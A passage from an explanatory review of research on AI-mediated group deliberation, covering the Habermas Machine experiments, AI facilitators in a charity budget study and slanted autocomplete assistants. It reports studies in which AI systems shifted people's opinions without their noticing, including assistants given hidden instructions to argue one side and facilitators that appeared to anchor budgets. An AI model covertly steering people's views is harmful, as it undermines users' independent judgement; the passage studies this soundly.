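Group agreement, the share of members who agree minus the share who disagree, rose by an average of about eight points in the main cohorts. In a group of five, it rises by 40 points when one person switches from the smaller side to the larger, and by 20 when one person moves from neutral to the larger side. An average rise of eight points is therefore equivalent to one extra person switching sides in every five discussions.

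The change is easier to see in the share of discussions where all the members were on the same side, which rose from 22.8 percent to 38.6 percent in the first main cohort. The other two cohorts shifted similarly. If each newly unanimous group had been only one member short of unanimity, these groups alone would account for three to six points of the first cohort's 8.6-point rise. Much of the convergence may have come from a last dissenter or undecided member joining everyone else.

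Participants' own accounts suggest less movement. After a discussion, they said their view had moved closer to the group's 30 percent of the time and had not changed 60 percent of the time. But in 67 percent of discussions, they chose the final group statement over their own original paragraph as the best expression of their current view. Many people must therefore have adopted the machine's wording without feeling they had changed their minds. Some may have thought the machine's wording expressed their view better than their own, as many British writers did when a chatbot rewrote their paragraphs.

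*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that results like these could mean either that participants engaged with one another's reasons and found common ground, or that the model found a framing everyone could accept. The paper calls the original result "underdetermined" rather than wrong. The ratings of the underlying issue partly answer this criticism, because a person who merely tolerates a statement has no need to change their answer on asylum or taxes. But the ratings don't show why people changed their answers.

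Tessler and colleagues found that the more strongly participants endorsed the final statement, the more their later ratings reflected the other members' initial opinions. The researchers think that a good statement of common ground helped people shift. The shift could also have come first, since someone whom the group has already persuaded will probably like a statement of the group's view.

### Groups without the machine

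The opinion exposure cohort tested whether people converge simply because they learn what others think. Participants in its 75 groups rated one another's written opinions instead of group statements. Their agreement fell by half a point, which was not a statistically significant change (p = 0.64), but the difference from the groups that used the machine was significant.

This shows that reading a few strangers' opinions is not enough to produce the effect. It does not show that people need a mediator to converge, because members of these groups could not reply to one another, wrote no critiques and never saw a text presented as their common view. People who spend an hour on a task about finding common ground may also feel some pressure to report having found it, and the comparison groups had less reason to feel that. Some convergence may also have gone unmeasured, since the agreement index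 does not change when members soften their views without changing sides.

People who can talk to each other seem to converge even without a mediator. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three for live text discussions without AI. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to receive Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting the police use live facial recognition in public. Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them about their reasoning, some answered similar questions alone in writing, and others watched an unrelated video.

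During the discussion, the gap between the most extreme members narrowed in all three conditions. On a seven-point scale, it shrank by an average of 0.37 points in the groups that had watched the video and 0.56 in those that had talked to the chatbot. The study measured convergence differently from the Habermas Machine experiments, so the sizes are not comparable. But the video groups converged without AI help at any stage, so the result from the opinion exposure cohort looks more like a finding about silent reading than about unmediated discussion.

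### When a person wrote the statement

For the human mediator cohort, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training but were not professionals. In each round, which had no critique stage, the other five read one statement by the mediator and one by the machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time.

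In the rounds that the human mediator won, opinions converged about as much as they did with the machine. Tessler and colleagues suggest that private mediation itself may cause the convergence, whoever writes the statement. If so, a good human mediator could produce it too.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because members also read the machine's statement in every round that the person won. Those rounds may have differed in other ways too. For example, the groups may have been easier to reconcile. Groups that saw only human statements would be a cleaner comparison. The result also covers only convergence, so it leaves open whether human mediators would have moved groups in the same political direction.

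### The pull toward the majority

Members disagreed at the start of 803 of the 1,047 main discussions, or 77 percent. The side that began with more members grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds, depending on the cohort, compared with 20 to 26 percent for the smaller side.

The pull toward the majority is probably stronger than it looks from the raw percentages, because random changes would produce the opposite pattern. If nobody persuaded anyone, but each member had a 10 percent chance of switching sides through carelessness or indecision, a majority of four to one would grow in about 7 percent of discussions and shrink in 31 percent, because four people could leave it and only one could join. A majority of three to two would grow in 14 percent and shrink in 22 percent.

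Members may have moved toward the majority because they saw several statements that favoured it. Tessler and colleagues checked this by measuring the share of each group's statements that fell on the majority's side of the group's median opinion. Groups with a larger share did not move significantly further toward the majority (p = 0.37). The researchers conclude that the content of the statements mattered, not mere exposure to the majority's view. However, they did not measure how far each statement leaned or how persuasive it was, so one especially effective text could still have influenced members. Members may also have wanted to fit in, or found that the larger side offered more reasons.

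Even if the mediator has no political lean, opinion across a whole population can shift in one direction when groups move toward their majorities. If 60 percent of the public supports a proposal and nobody is neutral, about 68 percent of randomly formed groups of five will start with a majority in favour. If 75 percent supports it, about 90 percent of groups will. When each group moves toward its majority, overall support rises, and the result looks the same as if the mediator had favoured the proposal.

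### Nine questions in a virtual citizens' assembly

Groups in the main cohorts discussed many different questions, which makes a common direction hard to find. The virtual citizens' assembly avoided this problem because every group received the same nine questions. The Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that recruits for citizens' assemblies, selected 200 people to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. It did not match them by political views, so one side may have been overrepresented if its members were more willing to take part. The participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023, without the expert testimony that a full assembly would provide.

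Tessler and colleagues found some evidence of a common shift on five of the nine questions. The table shows those five and the question on free childcare. The last column shows which side of British politics usually favours the direction opinion moved.

| Proposal | Before | After | Evidence for the shift | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% agree | 75% agree | Strong (p < 0.001) | Left |
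| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% agree | 51% agree | Strong (p < 0.001) | Left |
| Do more to encourage national pride | 42% agree | 57% agree | Marginal (p < 0.05) | Right |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% agree | 85% agree | Marginal (p < 0.05) | Left |
| Aim for net zero emissions by 2050 | 75% agree | 80% agree | Marginal (p < 0.05) | Left, weakly |
| Provide universal free childcare from birth | 33% oppose | 41% oppose | Not significant (p = 0.16) | Right |

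Views on rejoining the European Union did not move. The researchers also found no clear common shift on raising the retirement age from 66 to 68 or on whether the internet has been good for humanity.

These analyses were exploratory, so the team had not committed in advance to testing for particular shifts. With nine independent tests and no real change on any question, there would still be a 37 percent chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. A common correction for nine tests lowers the threshold to about 0.006. The shifts on prison and asylum pass it easily, but the other three may not.

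On two questions, whether to make asylum easier and whether to encourage national pride, support rose from below half to above it. A government that consulted people only after mediation would have found majority support for both, though neither had it an hour earlier.

### Did the assembly move left?

Four of the five shifts, including the two with the strongest evidence, went toward positions more common on the left. One would expect this from chatbots' usual questionnaire results, although the Habermas Machine was built from base models and never had a chatbot's post-training.

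This sorting is only approximate, because it relies on the reputations of British parties rather than the participants' own votes or beliefs. Cutting prison numbers and easing asylum rules are the clearest cases, because politicians on the right more often campaign for longer sentences and tighter borders. Trade unions and left-wing parties have traditionally pressed for a higher minimum wage, but Conservative governments have raised it too. Net zero is a weaker case still, since a Conservative government had already put the 2050 target into law in 2019. Counting it as a cross-party goal would leave three leftward shifts and one rightward.

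The main evidence against a simple leftward shift is that support for encouraging national pride rose by 15 points, as much as support for reducing the prison population. A mediator that pushed every group to the left should have lowered support for encouraging national pride or left it unchanged. It should also have raised support for rejoining the European Union and for free childcare, but support for rejoining did not change and support for free childcare fell slightly. Even if each of the five shifts had been equally likely to go left or right, at least four would have gone left about 19 percent of the time.

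These results are therefore poor evidence of a general push to the left, but they do not rule out a push on particular issues. The tests of individual models showed that a model can lean one way on immigration and another on policing, and an average across nine questions could hide both leanings.

A pull toward the majority explains some of the shifts better. Most people already favoured fewer prisoners, a higher minimum wage and the net zero target, and all three became more popular. But it does not easily explain why support rose for easier asylum, which only 39 percent favoured at the start, and it would predict less opposition to free childcare, when opposition in fact grew. Whether it explains the shift on national pride depends on how many of the other 58 percent were neutral.

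All five shifts were also toward agreeing with the proposal in the question, whether it was left-wing or right-wing. The Swedish election study found that language models often write supportively about a proposal when nobody tells them which side to take, so a mediator could conceivably favour "yes" over "no". The developers' test for bias did not support this explanation. It is also easy to find a pattern in five results after seeing them, and childcare does not fit this one. Researchers could test the explanation by asking half the groups whether to make asylum easier and the other half whether to make it harder.

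The shifts may also have come from the participants themselves. Supporters of easier asylum might have had more moving stories to tell, or opponents might have known less about the subject and been more open to persuasion. The assembly cannot show whether this happened, because no group discussed the same nine questions without the machine.

In a comparable study by Li and colleagues, participants moved toward opposing Medicaid work requirements by 0.33 points on a seven-point scale and toward opposing police use of facial recognition by 0.34, while their views on public broadcasting stayed about the same. The direction of change did not differ between participants who had talked to the chatbot beforehand and those who had watched a video. Participants gave their first ratings after reading a neutral introduction to the policy, so the introduction cannot explain the later movement. Opposition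 to work requirements is a left-wing position in the United States, while people on both the left and the right have concerns about facial recognition.

Opinions can thus drift in one direction across many groups when only other people influence participants during the discussion. This makes it more plausible that the assembly's results arose without steering by the AI mediator, but does not establish it, because the country, the issues and the form of discussion differed.

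### Reanalyses of the data

The published data include each person's ratings before and after the assembly, so other researchers could re-estimate the shifts with different methods. Nobody appears to have published such an analysis. Researchers who have reanalyzed the data so far have studied other questions.

The most relevant is by Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, who examined whether vague group statements won more agreement. They left out the question about the internet, which does not propose a policy, and collected 612 winning statements on the other eight. A language model then played 30 people with different interests, and judged whether each of 60 concrete policies was compatible with each statement. A statement counts as ambiguous if these simulated readers disagree about what it allows. If *x* is the share who think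 a policy fits the statement, the score for that policy is

4 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

The score is 1 when the readers split evenly, 0.36 when nine in ten give the same answer and 0 when all of them do. The statement's ambiguity is its average score over all 60 policies.

To compare ambiguity with agreement, the team used only the 203 rounds in which the group began with members on both sides. The more ambiguous the statement, the fewer members strongly agreed with it, and the more members slightly agreed or were neutral. The share who disagreed hardly changed, so ambiguity seemed to weaken support without persuading opponents.

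This counts against the idea that a mediator can gain approval by being vague, but it is not conclusive. The analysis included only statements that had won their elections, so it cannot show whether vague drafts tend to beat specific ones. The simulated readers may also be poor judges of ambiguity. At least one of those created for the British question about prisons was a Michigan homeowner worried about property tax, and in a test on 20 university speech policies, the correlation between the simulated readers' scores and those of real people was only 0.48.

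While cleaning the data, Dong and colleagues also found 29 statements with extraneous text. One began with a reasonable paragraph about prisons, followed by comments, supposedly from the participants, that the group had "worked really well together" and that the tool had helped people overcome their fear of working in groups. Dong and colleagues removed this text before scoring the statements. If group members saw it during the experiment, it might have encouraged them to agree by giving the impression that agreement had come easily.

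*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses the opinions that participants wrote about 301 policy questions, but not data from the later stages of the process, so it provides no evidence on whether the machine changed anyone's mind.

### Attempts with newer models

The Habermas Machine runs on versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. Several studies have tested parts of the experiment, but no published study appears to have repeated all of it, including the before-and-after ratings, with a current model and real participants.

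*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) rebuilt the drafting and selection steps with Gemma 2 9B and varied the number of drafts from 1 to 50. More drafts brought no clear improvement. On the study's main measure, where lower is better, the statements scored 15.54 with one draft, 19.61 with twenty and 15.55 with fifty. This seems to conflict with the developers' finding that the simulated election was the most important part of their system. But language models, not group members, produced the scores, and a reward model trained on thousands of real rankings may select better statements than the study's improvised replacement.

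*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) compared networks made up of humans, of copies of Grok, and of both. Opinions in the mixed network appeared to converge faster than those in the human one, which ended up the most polarized of the three. But the researchers ran the human and mixed networks only once each, so the difference could easily be due to who took part. Grok's statements were also more detailed from the start and often cited authorities such as the World Health Organization, so they may have persuaded people instead of mediating between them.

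The missing replication matters because the original results come from one system. The shifts on asylum and national pride could grow, disappear or reverse with a different model, even if participants approved of its statements just as much.

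## How live AI facilitators shifted a charity budget

Unlike the virtual citizens' assembly, the charity experiments by Parisi and colleagues included groups that discussed the same questions without AI. Each person also divided a budget by percentage before and after the discussion, which made shifts easy to quantify.

### The task and the facilitators

The team had $7,200 to give to nine charities, including the Global Fund for Women, Clean Ocean Action and charities for orphans, wildlife and aid to Sudan. Participants worked in groups of three for three rounds. In each round they saw three of the charities, privately divided a budget among them, discussed it in a five-minute text chat and privately divided it again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the final donations, so members had a reason to compromise.

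Study 1 (204 people) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. All three had the same short instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. Study 2 (675 people) used only Gemini and compared two facilitation styles with no facilitation. The summarizing facilitator recapped what people had said and pointed out where they agreed or differed. The principles-based facilitator looked for problems, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing without giving reasons, and usually responded with a question. Both had instructions to be neutral. Every group had one round under each condition, in random order.

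| Study 2, average per discussion | No facilitator | Summarizing | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement score (0–100) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words from the three members | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Unevenness of participation (variance in messages) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
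| Share for the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |

Neither facilitator significantly changed how much groups came to agree. There was little room for improvement, because at least half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in perfect agreement. Participants still clearly preferred having a facilitator, especially those who said the outcome mattered to them.

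The facilitators seemed to change where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 3.8 percentage points less with the summarizing facilitator than with none, and 5.5 points less with the principles-based one. An agreement score does not show this, since three people who all settle on 25 percent agree as closely as three who all settle on 30.

The sums were small. Groups in Study 2 directed $6,281 in total, and if every discussion had counted equally, the two shifts together would have cost the fund about $65. The fund still received $838 from the two studies, slightly more than an equal share. But 5.5 percentage points of a city budget could be a great deal of money.

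### How a restated number can move a group

After reading the transcripts, the researchers suggested that the facilitators caused the shifts by repeating members' proposals, including unusual ones. A repeated proposal can act as an anchor, a number that pulls people's judgments toward it. The proposal may also seem more legitimate once a neutral party has stated it.

In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Cal divide a budget among a women's fund, an ocean charity and a children's charity. Cal would give the women's fund only 5 percent. The facilitator says, "Cal has proposed 5, 45 and 50. How do the rest of you feel about that?" Suppose Ana and Ben each move 30 percent of the way toward Cal's numbers.

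| | Women's fund | Oceans | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, before | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| Ben, before | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| Cal, throughout | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| **Average before** | **23.3** | **36.7** | **40.0** |
| Ana, after | 26 | 34.5 | 39.5 |
| Ben, after | 22.5 | 38 | 39.5 |
| **Average after** | **17.8** | **39.2** | **43.0** |

The women's fund loses 5.5 points, although the facilitator reported Cal's proposal accurately and gave no opinion. Repeating Ana's split instead would have added 3.5 points, and repeating Ben's would have added 2. These effects cancel out if the facilitator repeats all three equally often. Anchoring therefore produces drift across many groups only if facilitators repeat proposals from one end more often, or if those proposals shift groups more.

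This can happen without any political lean. Someone who wants to give a charity nothing may propose a split such as 50/50/0, which is easy to repeat and remember. A facilitator that favoured clear proposals would then work against whichever charity had the most determined opponents. A left-wing lean would also be an odd explanation, since it should have helped a women's rights charity.

One published transcript from Study 1 resembles the invented example. One member gave two animal charities 40 percent each and an orphans' charity 20. Another had given the orphans nothing but said this could "definitely change". Gemini repeated both splits without mentioning the offer to change. The first member then said that 50 percent for each animal charity would be fine too, and Gemini repeated 50/50/0 in each of its next four messages. By the last of these, less than three minutes into the discussion,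 everyone had accepted that split. However, the group might well have reached the same result alone, since all three members had favoured animals from the start. Gemini also asked twice whether anyone wanted to give the orphans something.

A facilitator can also shift a budget by making a mistake. In a group led by GPT-5 mini, one member wanted 40 percent for children, 40 for Sudan and 20 for the rainforest. The member later wrote "40-40-20" and added that the 20 was for the rainforest, but GPT recorded it as 40 for the rainforest and 20 for Sudan. Its last proposal, an average of the members' splits, therefore gave Sudan 45 percent instead of about 52. The chat ended four seconds later, before anyone could object.

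These transcripts show that such things happen, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often. An appendix lists words that the facilitators often used when discussing two of the charities, such as "split" and "proposed". The list confirms that the facilitators repeated people's proposals, but it doesn't show whether anyone moved toward those proposals.

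Anchoring also does not explain the results very well. If repetition was the main cause, the summarizing facilitator should probably have had a larger effect than the principles-based one, but it had a smaller effect. The shifts tended to be larger for charities where people's allocations varied more. That fits anchoring, because such charities attract more unusual proposals, but differences due to chance would also be larger for them.

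### Could the shift be a fluke?

The researchers chose their sample size to study consensus, and they describe the results for individual charities as exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators, there were 18 possible comparisons with the groups that had no facilitator. Correcting for these comparisons lowers the significance threshold to about 0.003. Both results for the Global Fund for Women had p-values below 0.001, so they remain significant after the correction.

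A more serious problem is that members of a group are not independent. Each group discussed the fund once, with about 75 groups, or 225 people, under each condition. But three people who settle on the same split provide little more information than one person. The paper names a standard test for comparing two averages but doesn't specify whether it treated people or groups as the unit. If it used people, and if every group had agreed completely, a reported p-value of 0.001 should have been about 0.06. That is the worst case, and the reported values may have been well below 0.001, but the correction could still matter a great deal because perfect agreement was so common in this study.

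Both results also depend on the same comparison groups, which had no facilitator. If those groups happened to be unusually generous to the fund, both facilitators would appear to have reduced its share. The published comparison uses final allocations without subtracting the initial ones, so some of the gap may have existed before the discussion. The fund also competed against different charities in different groups. It might do better against two environmental charities than against two children's charities, and random assignment would balance this only approximately.

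The appendices recheck the consensus result with other measures of agreement, but include no similar check on the charity results. A reanalysis could compare changes from the initial allocations and treat each group as a single unit. Until someone does this, the experiment is only suggestive evidence of steering, and the 5.5-point figure is too uncertain to use as an estimate for other settings.

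The evidence for a second reported shift is weaker. In Study 1, Gemini seemed to increase donations to the International Fund for Animal Welfare compared with groups that had no facilitator. But Study 1 had no such groups, so the comparison must rely on people from Study 2, and the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

The experiment had no human facilitator for comparison, so it cannot show whether the problem is specific to AI. A person who recaps a discussion might anchor it in the same way. The researchers argue that human facilitators are too expensive for five-minute meetings, so the realistic alternative to an AI facilitator is no facilitator. That is a fair reason for the design, but the experiment still can't show whether a public body that replaced its human facilitators with Gemini would see more steering or less.

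### Feeling included and taking part

Many participants said they preferred a facilitator because it had made the discussion more inclusive. This reason appeared in 90 comments from people who preferred the summarizing facilitator and 106 from people who preferred the principles-based one. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion" because messages were no more evenly distributed among members than in discussions without a facilitator, even though the principles-based facilitator chose to invite quiet members to speak 251 times.

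The term may be too strong. A facilitator that acknowledges a quiet member's point could make that person more influential without getting them to write more, and counting messages would miss this. But the ratings don't show greater inclusion either, since people reported immediately after each round that they felt about equally heard with and without a facilitator. In Study 2, the summarizing facilitator also wrote more words than the three members combined, and in Study 1 Gemini wrote more than four times as many.

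The researchers also report greater trust in the facilitated process. But they did not ask participants about trust after any of the rounds, and satisfaction was the same with and without a facilitator. The claim seems to be based on participants' preference for facilitated rounds.

Some facilitators do broaden participation. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 281 groups of five chose a host city for a sporting event, with different members holding different facts. A GPT-4o facilitator got groups to share more information, mainly by drawing more out of the least active members. Its instructions made this the first priority, which may explain the difference from the charity experiments.

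A live facilitator can also make people feel less included. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports two experiments in which 4,397 people in Britain discussed whether healthcare should use AI. Three times in ten minutes, a bot introduced an argument nobody had mentioned, from a list based on a survey of experts. Groups with the bot raised about 8 to 13 percent more distinct arguments in most versions, but participation was no more balanced. In the larger experiment, people usually rated the discussion as less representative when the bot was present. Participants may prefer a facilitator that repeats their own points to one that introduces other people's, even if the second exposes them to more of the debate.

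### Which way other groups moved

Few experiments with live facilitators report which way groups moved. Vuk and colleagues asked participants beforehand for their position on AI in healthcare, but their main results are about arguments, participation and representation.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest change in decisions. In the study, 138 groups of three tried to choose the best of three job candidates, again with information spread across the members. As facilitator, GPT-5 summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and challenged early agreement. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5 percent of groups with a facilitator and 32.6 percent of groups without one. GPT-5 had no access to the candidates' ratings or the correct answer.

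A facilitator can therefore change which option wins without having any view of the options. In this task, which had a correct answer, the change was an improvement. On asylum or taxation, there would be no correct answer against which to judge a similar change. But in the host-city experiment, neither GPT-4o nor a human facilitator significantly changed the final decision. That task may have been harder, because every member's information initially pointed to the same wrong city, while the members of each hiring group started with information favouring different candidates.

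A small pilot study suggests that summarizing may strengthen a group's initial leaning. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues had 16 students in the Netherlands discuss offshore wind power and compulsory energy improvements to homes. One AI facilitator summarized the discussion and looked for common ground, while another introduced missing perspectives drawn from a national survey. More students moved further in their group's original direction with the summarizing facilitator than with the other one. The study had only four groups and no discussions without AI, so it cannot show that summarizing caused the difference, but larger experiments should test whether it does. A facilitator could cause this kind of drift without having a political slant, as with the pull toward the majority in the Habermas Machine experiments.

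Evidence from Finland about a facilitator that does less is more reassuring. Herne and Grönlund's *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* covers 671 people who discussed drug policy and fuel taxation. The organizers randomly assigned them to meet in person with a human moderator, online with a human moderator, or online with an automated one. Opinions moved in the same direction in all three conditions, although the amount of change varied slightly. The briefing materials that all participants received, and the experts they could question, may have set that direction.

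The automated moderator was part of a platform developed at Stanford University. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, who helped develop it, write in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) that the moderator manages the speaking queue, prompts quiet participants and suggests arguments that organizers have approved but the group has barely discussed. It does not summarize, take positions or push for consensus. They say a trial in Nepal mostly produced similar findings. Because the moderator never repeats anyone's proposal, it cannot anchor a group in the way Parisi and colleagues describe, but its list of approved arguments could still favour one side.

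Another option is to keep the model out of the group discussion, as Li and colleagues did when they had some participants talk to a chatbot beforehand. The chatbot was instructed to be neutral and not to press people to change their minds. It had no access to other members' opinions, so it could not anchor the rest of the group on one person's proposal.

Using the chatbot changed when people's opinions moved, but not in which direction. About 30 percent of its users changed their rating of the policy before the group discussion, compared with 17 percent of those who watched an unrelated video, but the total change was similar by the end. This is good evidence against a large push in one direction on the three policies in that experiment. A chatbot with less careful instructions might have behaved differently, and the researchers warn that their results do not apply to ordinary commercial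 models.

*How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a further Finnish experiment from spring 2026, in which about 400 students discussed the use of AI in higher education. The researchers varied whether AI helped the students learn about the issue and whether it helped combine their views, and measured their attitudes before and after. This design could help separate the effects of what a model teaches people and how it presents their opinions.

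## How slanted text changes minds, and how small shifts add up

A slanted group statement does little harm unless it changes what members think or decide. Experiments with mediators rarely isolate that effect, but researchers have closely studied a similar situation, in which an AI assistant suggests text favouring one side while people write about a public issue. Many of these writers move closer to the assistant's position without noticing its slant.

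### Writing with a slanted assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest had an assistant built on GPT-3 that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

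People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as those who wrote alone. In a later survey, 45 percent of people whose assistant praised social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. The shifts in survey answers were small, at 0.22 standard deviations for the positive assistant and 0.19 for the negative one.

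Laziness explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the task wrote posts that leaned toward the assistant's view. Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10 percent of those who shared the assistant's view, and 30 percent of those who didn't, said its suggestions were unbalanced.

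The study did not measure opinions before the task, so it could compare groups but not track how individuals' opinions changed. Williams-Ceci and colleagues fixed this in a larger follow-up, published in Science Advances in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools, some of them with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured it. Those who received the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone.

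About 30 percent of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their attitudes shifted too. It is hard to attribute this shift to self-selection, because people who reject arguments for testing are probably more opposed to it than average.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a slanted assistant moved from their earlier positions toward its side, while those who wrote alone did not. The researchers warned some participants about the slant beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people with AI help called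 the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". The experiments measured only short-term effects.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by interviewing 19 people who had just written with a slanted assistant and analysing logs from 1,291 sessions. They showed each interviewee a replay of the session. Writers often stopped to judge a suggestion before they had finished working out their own idea, then built on what they had read. Topics the assistant suggested tended to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text people had accepted directly. The writers still felt in control because they could always edit the result.

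### Reading a group statement is different

A member of a Habermas Machine group writes an opinion before seeing any of the machine's text, so the machine cannot interrupt the member's first attempt to think through the issue. After that, the member mostly reads, which probably weakens the machine's influence. In the standardized testing experiment, another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing alone, and Dolan reports that the list had less effect than the live suggestions. The assistants were also deliberately one-sided, while a mediator's slant would usually be subtler.

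However, a group statement has an authority that autocomplete lacks, because it seems to reflect what the other members think. Someone who would dismiss a chatbot's opinion on asylum might take the same sentence seriously as a summary of four neighbours' views. The co-writing experiments did not test this.

Experiments in which people only read are a closer match. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock search results on four public issues. Those whose page included an AI summary reported attitudes and policy preferences closer to the summary's stance than those who saw no summary did. A summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than one in the middle.

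The slant can also be unintended. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, compared AI summaries of historical events with Wikipedia entries. Digital Watch's *How AI training data is influencing what users believe* reports that GPT-4o's default summaries led to more liberal opinions than the Wikipedia entries did among about 1,900 participants, although nobody had asked the model to persuade anyone. Wikipedia may have a slant of its own, so the comparison doesn't show whether either account is neutral. But it suggests that two factual accounts of the same events can leave readers with different opinions.

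The effect of wording alone is probably small for any one reader. In experiments by Röttger and colleagues, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers an average of only 1.4 points further than the human originals on a 100-point scale. Half a point on a five-point scale would be about 12 points on that scale, but that figure compares a slanted assistant with no assistant, whereas the 1.4-point figure compares two versions of one person's argument. A mediator that reworded members' opinions would be more like the second comparison, but one that left out a side's main argument could have a larger effect.

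### An unseen neighbour with a fixed opinion

A small shift could grow if people pass it on. Tsirtsis and colleagues measured the slant that models add when they rewrite people's posts, and also built a mathematical model of a whole social network communicating through such rewrites.

Each person's opinion is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). In every round, people combine their original opinion with what they read from their neighbours, meaning the people who influence them:

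new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average of neighbours' rewritten opinions

Here λ is stubbornness, the weight that people give to their original opinion. The AI rewrites each opinion by pulling it toward a neutral point, which is the one opinion it would leave unchanged:

rewritten opinion = m × actual opinion + (1 − m) × neutral point

The strength of the AI's pull is therefore 1 − m. Suppose λ is 0.3, m is 0.8, the neutral point is 0.7 and the population's average opinion is 0.5. Each person's new opinion is then 30 percent their original view, 56 percent their neighbours' actual views and 14 percent the AI's neutral point. The effect is the same as giving everyone an extra, unseen neighbour whose opinion stays at 0.7.

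If the AI rewrote everyone's original opinion once, the average would rise from 0.5 to 0.54, a difference of 0.04 called the one-off bias. In the first round, people give what they read a weight of only 70 percent, so their own average rises by 0.028. In the next round, the AI rewrites these shifted opinions. 56 percent of the existing shift carries over, and another 0.028 is added. This repeats until the average settles.

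| Round | Average opinion | Shift from the start | Shift as a multiple of the one-off bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.528 | 0.028 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.544 | 0.044 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.552 | 0.052 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.060 | 1.5 |
| Long run | 0.564 | 0.064 | 1.6 |

Tsirtsis and colleagues give a formula for the final result:

long-run shift = one-off bias × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

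With these numbers, the long-run shift is 0.04 × 0.7 / 0.44, or about 0.064. The network amplifies the bias only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, meaning that people give more weight to their neighbours' actual views than to their own original opinion. If people gave their original opinion a weight of 0.6, for example, the long-run shift would be about 0.024, which is less than the one-off bias of 0.04.

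The direction of the drift depends on the population's starting opinion as well as on the AI. A town that started at 0.8 would move down by about 0.03, because the AI pulls everyone toward 0.7. The same system could therefore make one town more favourable to a proposal and another less favourable, and an average over both might show little drift.

The team also ran simulations on part of Twitter's network, with about 80,000 users, using rewrites based on how Gemma 3 12B had edited real posts. When 60 percent of users had the model edit their posts about abortion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. That is the maximum across many combinations of stubbornness and starting opinion, so it should not be read as typical. In the simple formula, the multiple is always below (1 − λ)/λ, or about 2.3 when λ is 0.3. It could reach 8.9 only if people gave their original opinion a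 weight (λ) of about a tenth or less. Even with a large multiple, the shift can be small if the one-off bias is tiny.

The formula assumes that everyone is equally stubborn, that each person exerts as much influence in total as they receive, and that the AI rewrites every message in the same linear way. The simulations vary stubbornness and let only some users adopt the AI, but they still assume that readers treat a rewritten post as the writer's real opinion, and they leave out news, events and traditional media. Other researchers have tested the underlying model of social influence on people, but no one has yet tested the version with AI this way. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study on a real platform.

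A bias also has less time to build up in a mediated discussion than on a social network. A Habermas Machine session has only two rounds of statements, and in the worked example the shift doesn't exceed the one-off bias until the second round. The risk would be greater if a council used the same mediator with the same residents every month, or gave published group statements to later groups as background reading.

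Some evidence suggests that repeated exposure to a biased AI can teach people its bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. Over 300 trials, they changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed, and the interaction increased their own bias. Political opinions may be harder to change than quick judgements about faces.

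### When models talk to one another

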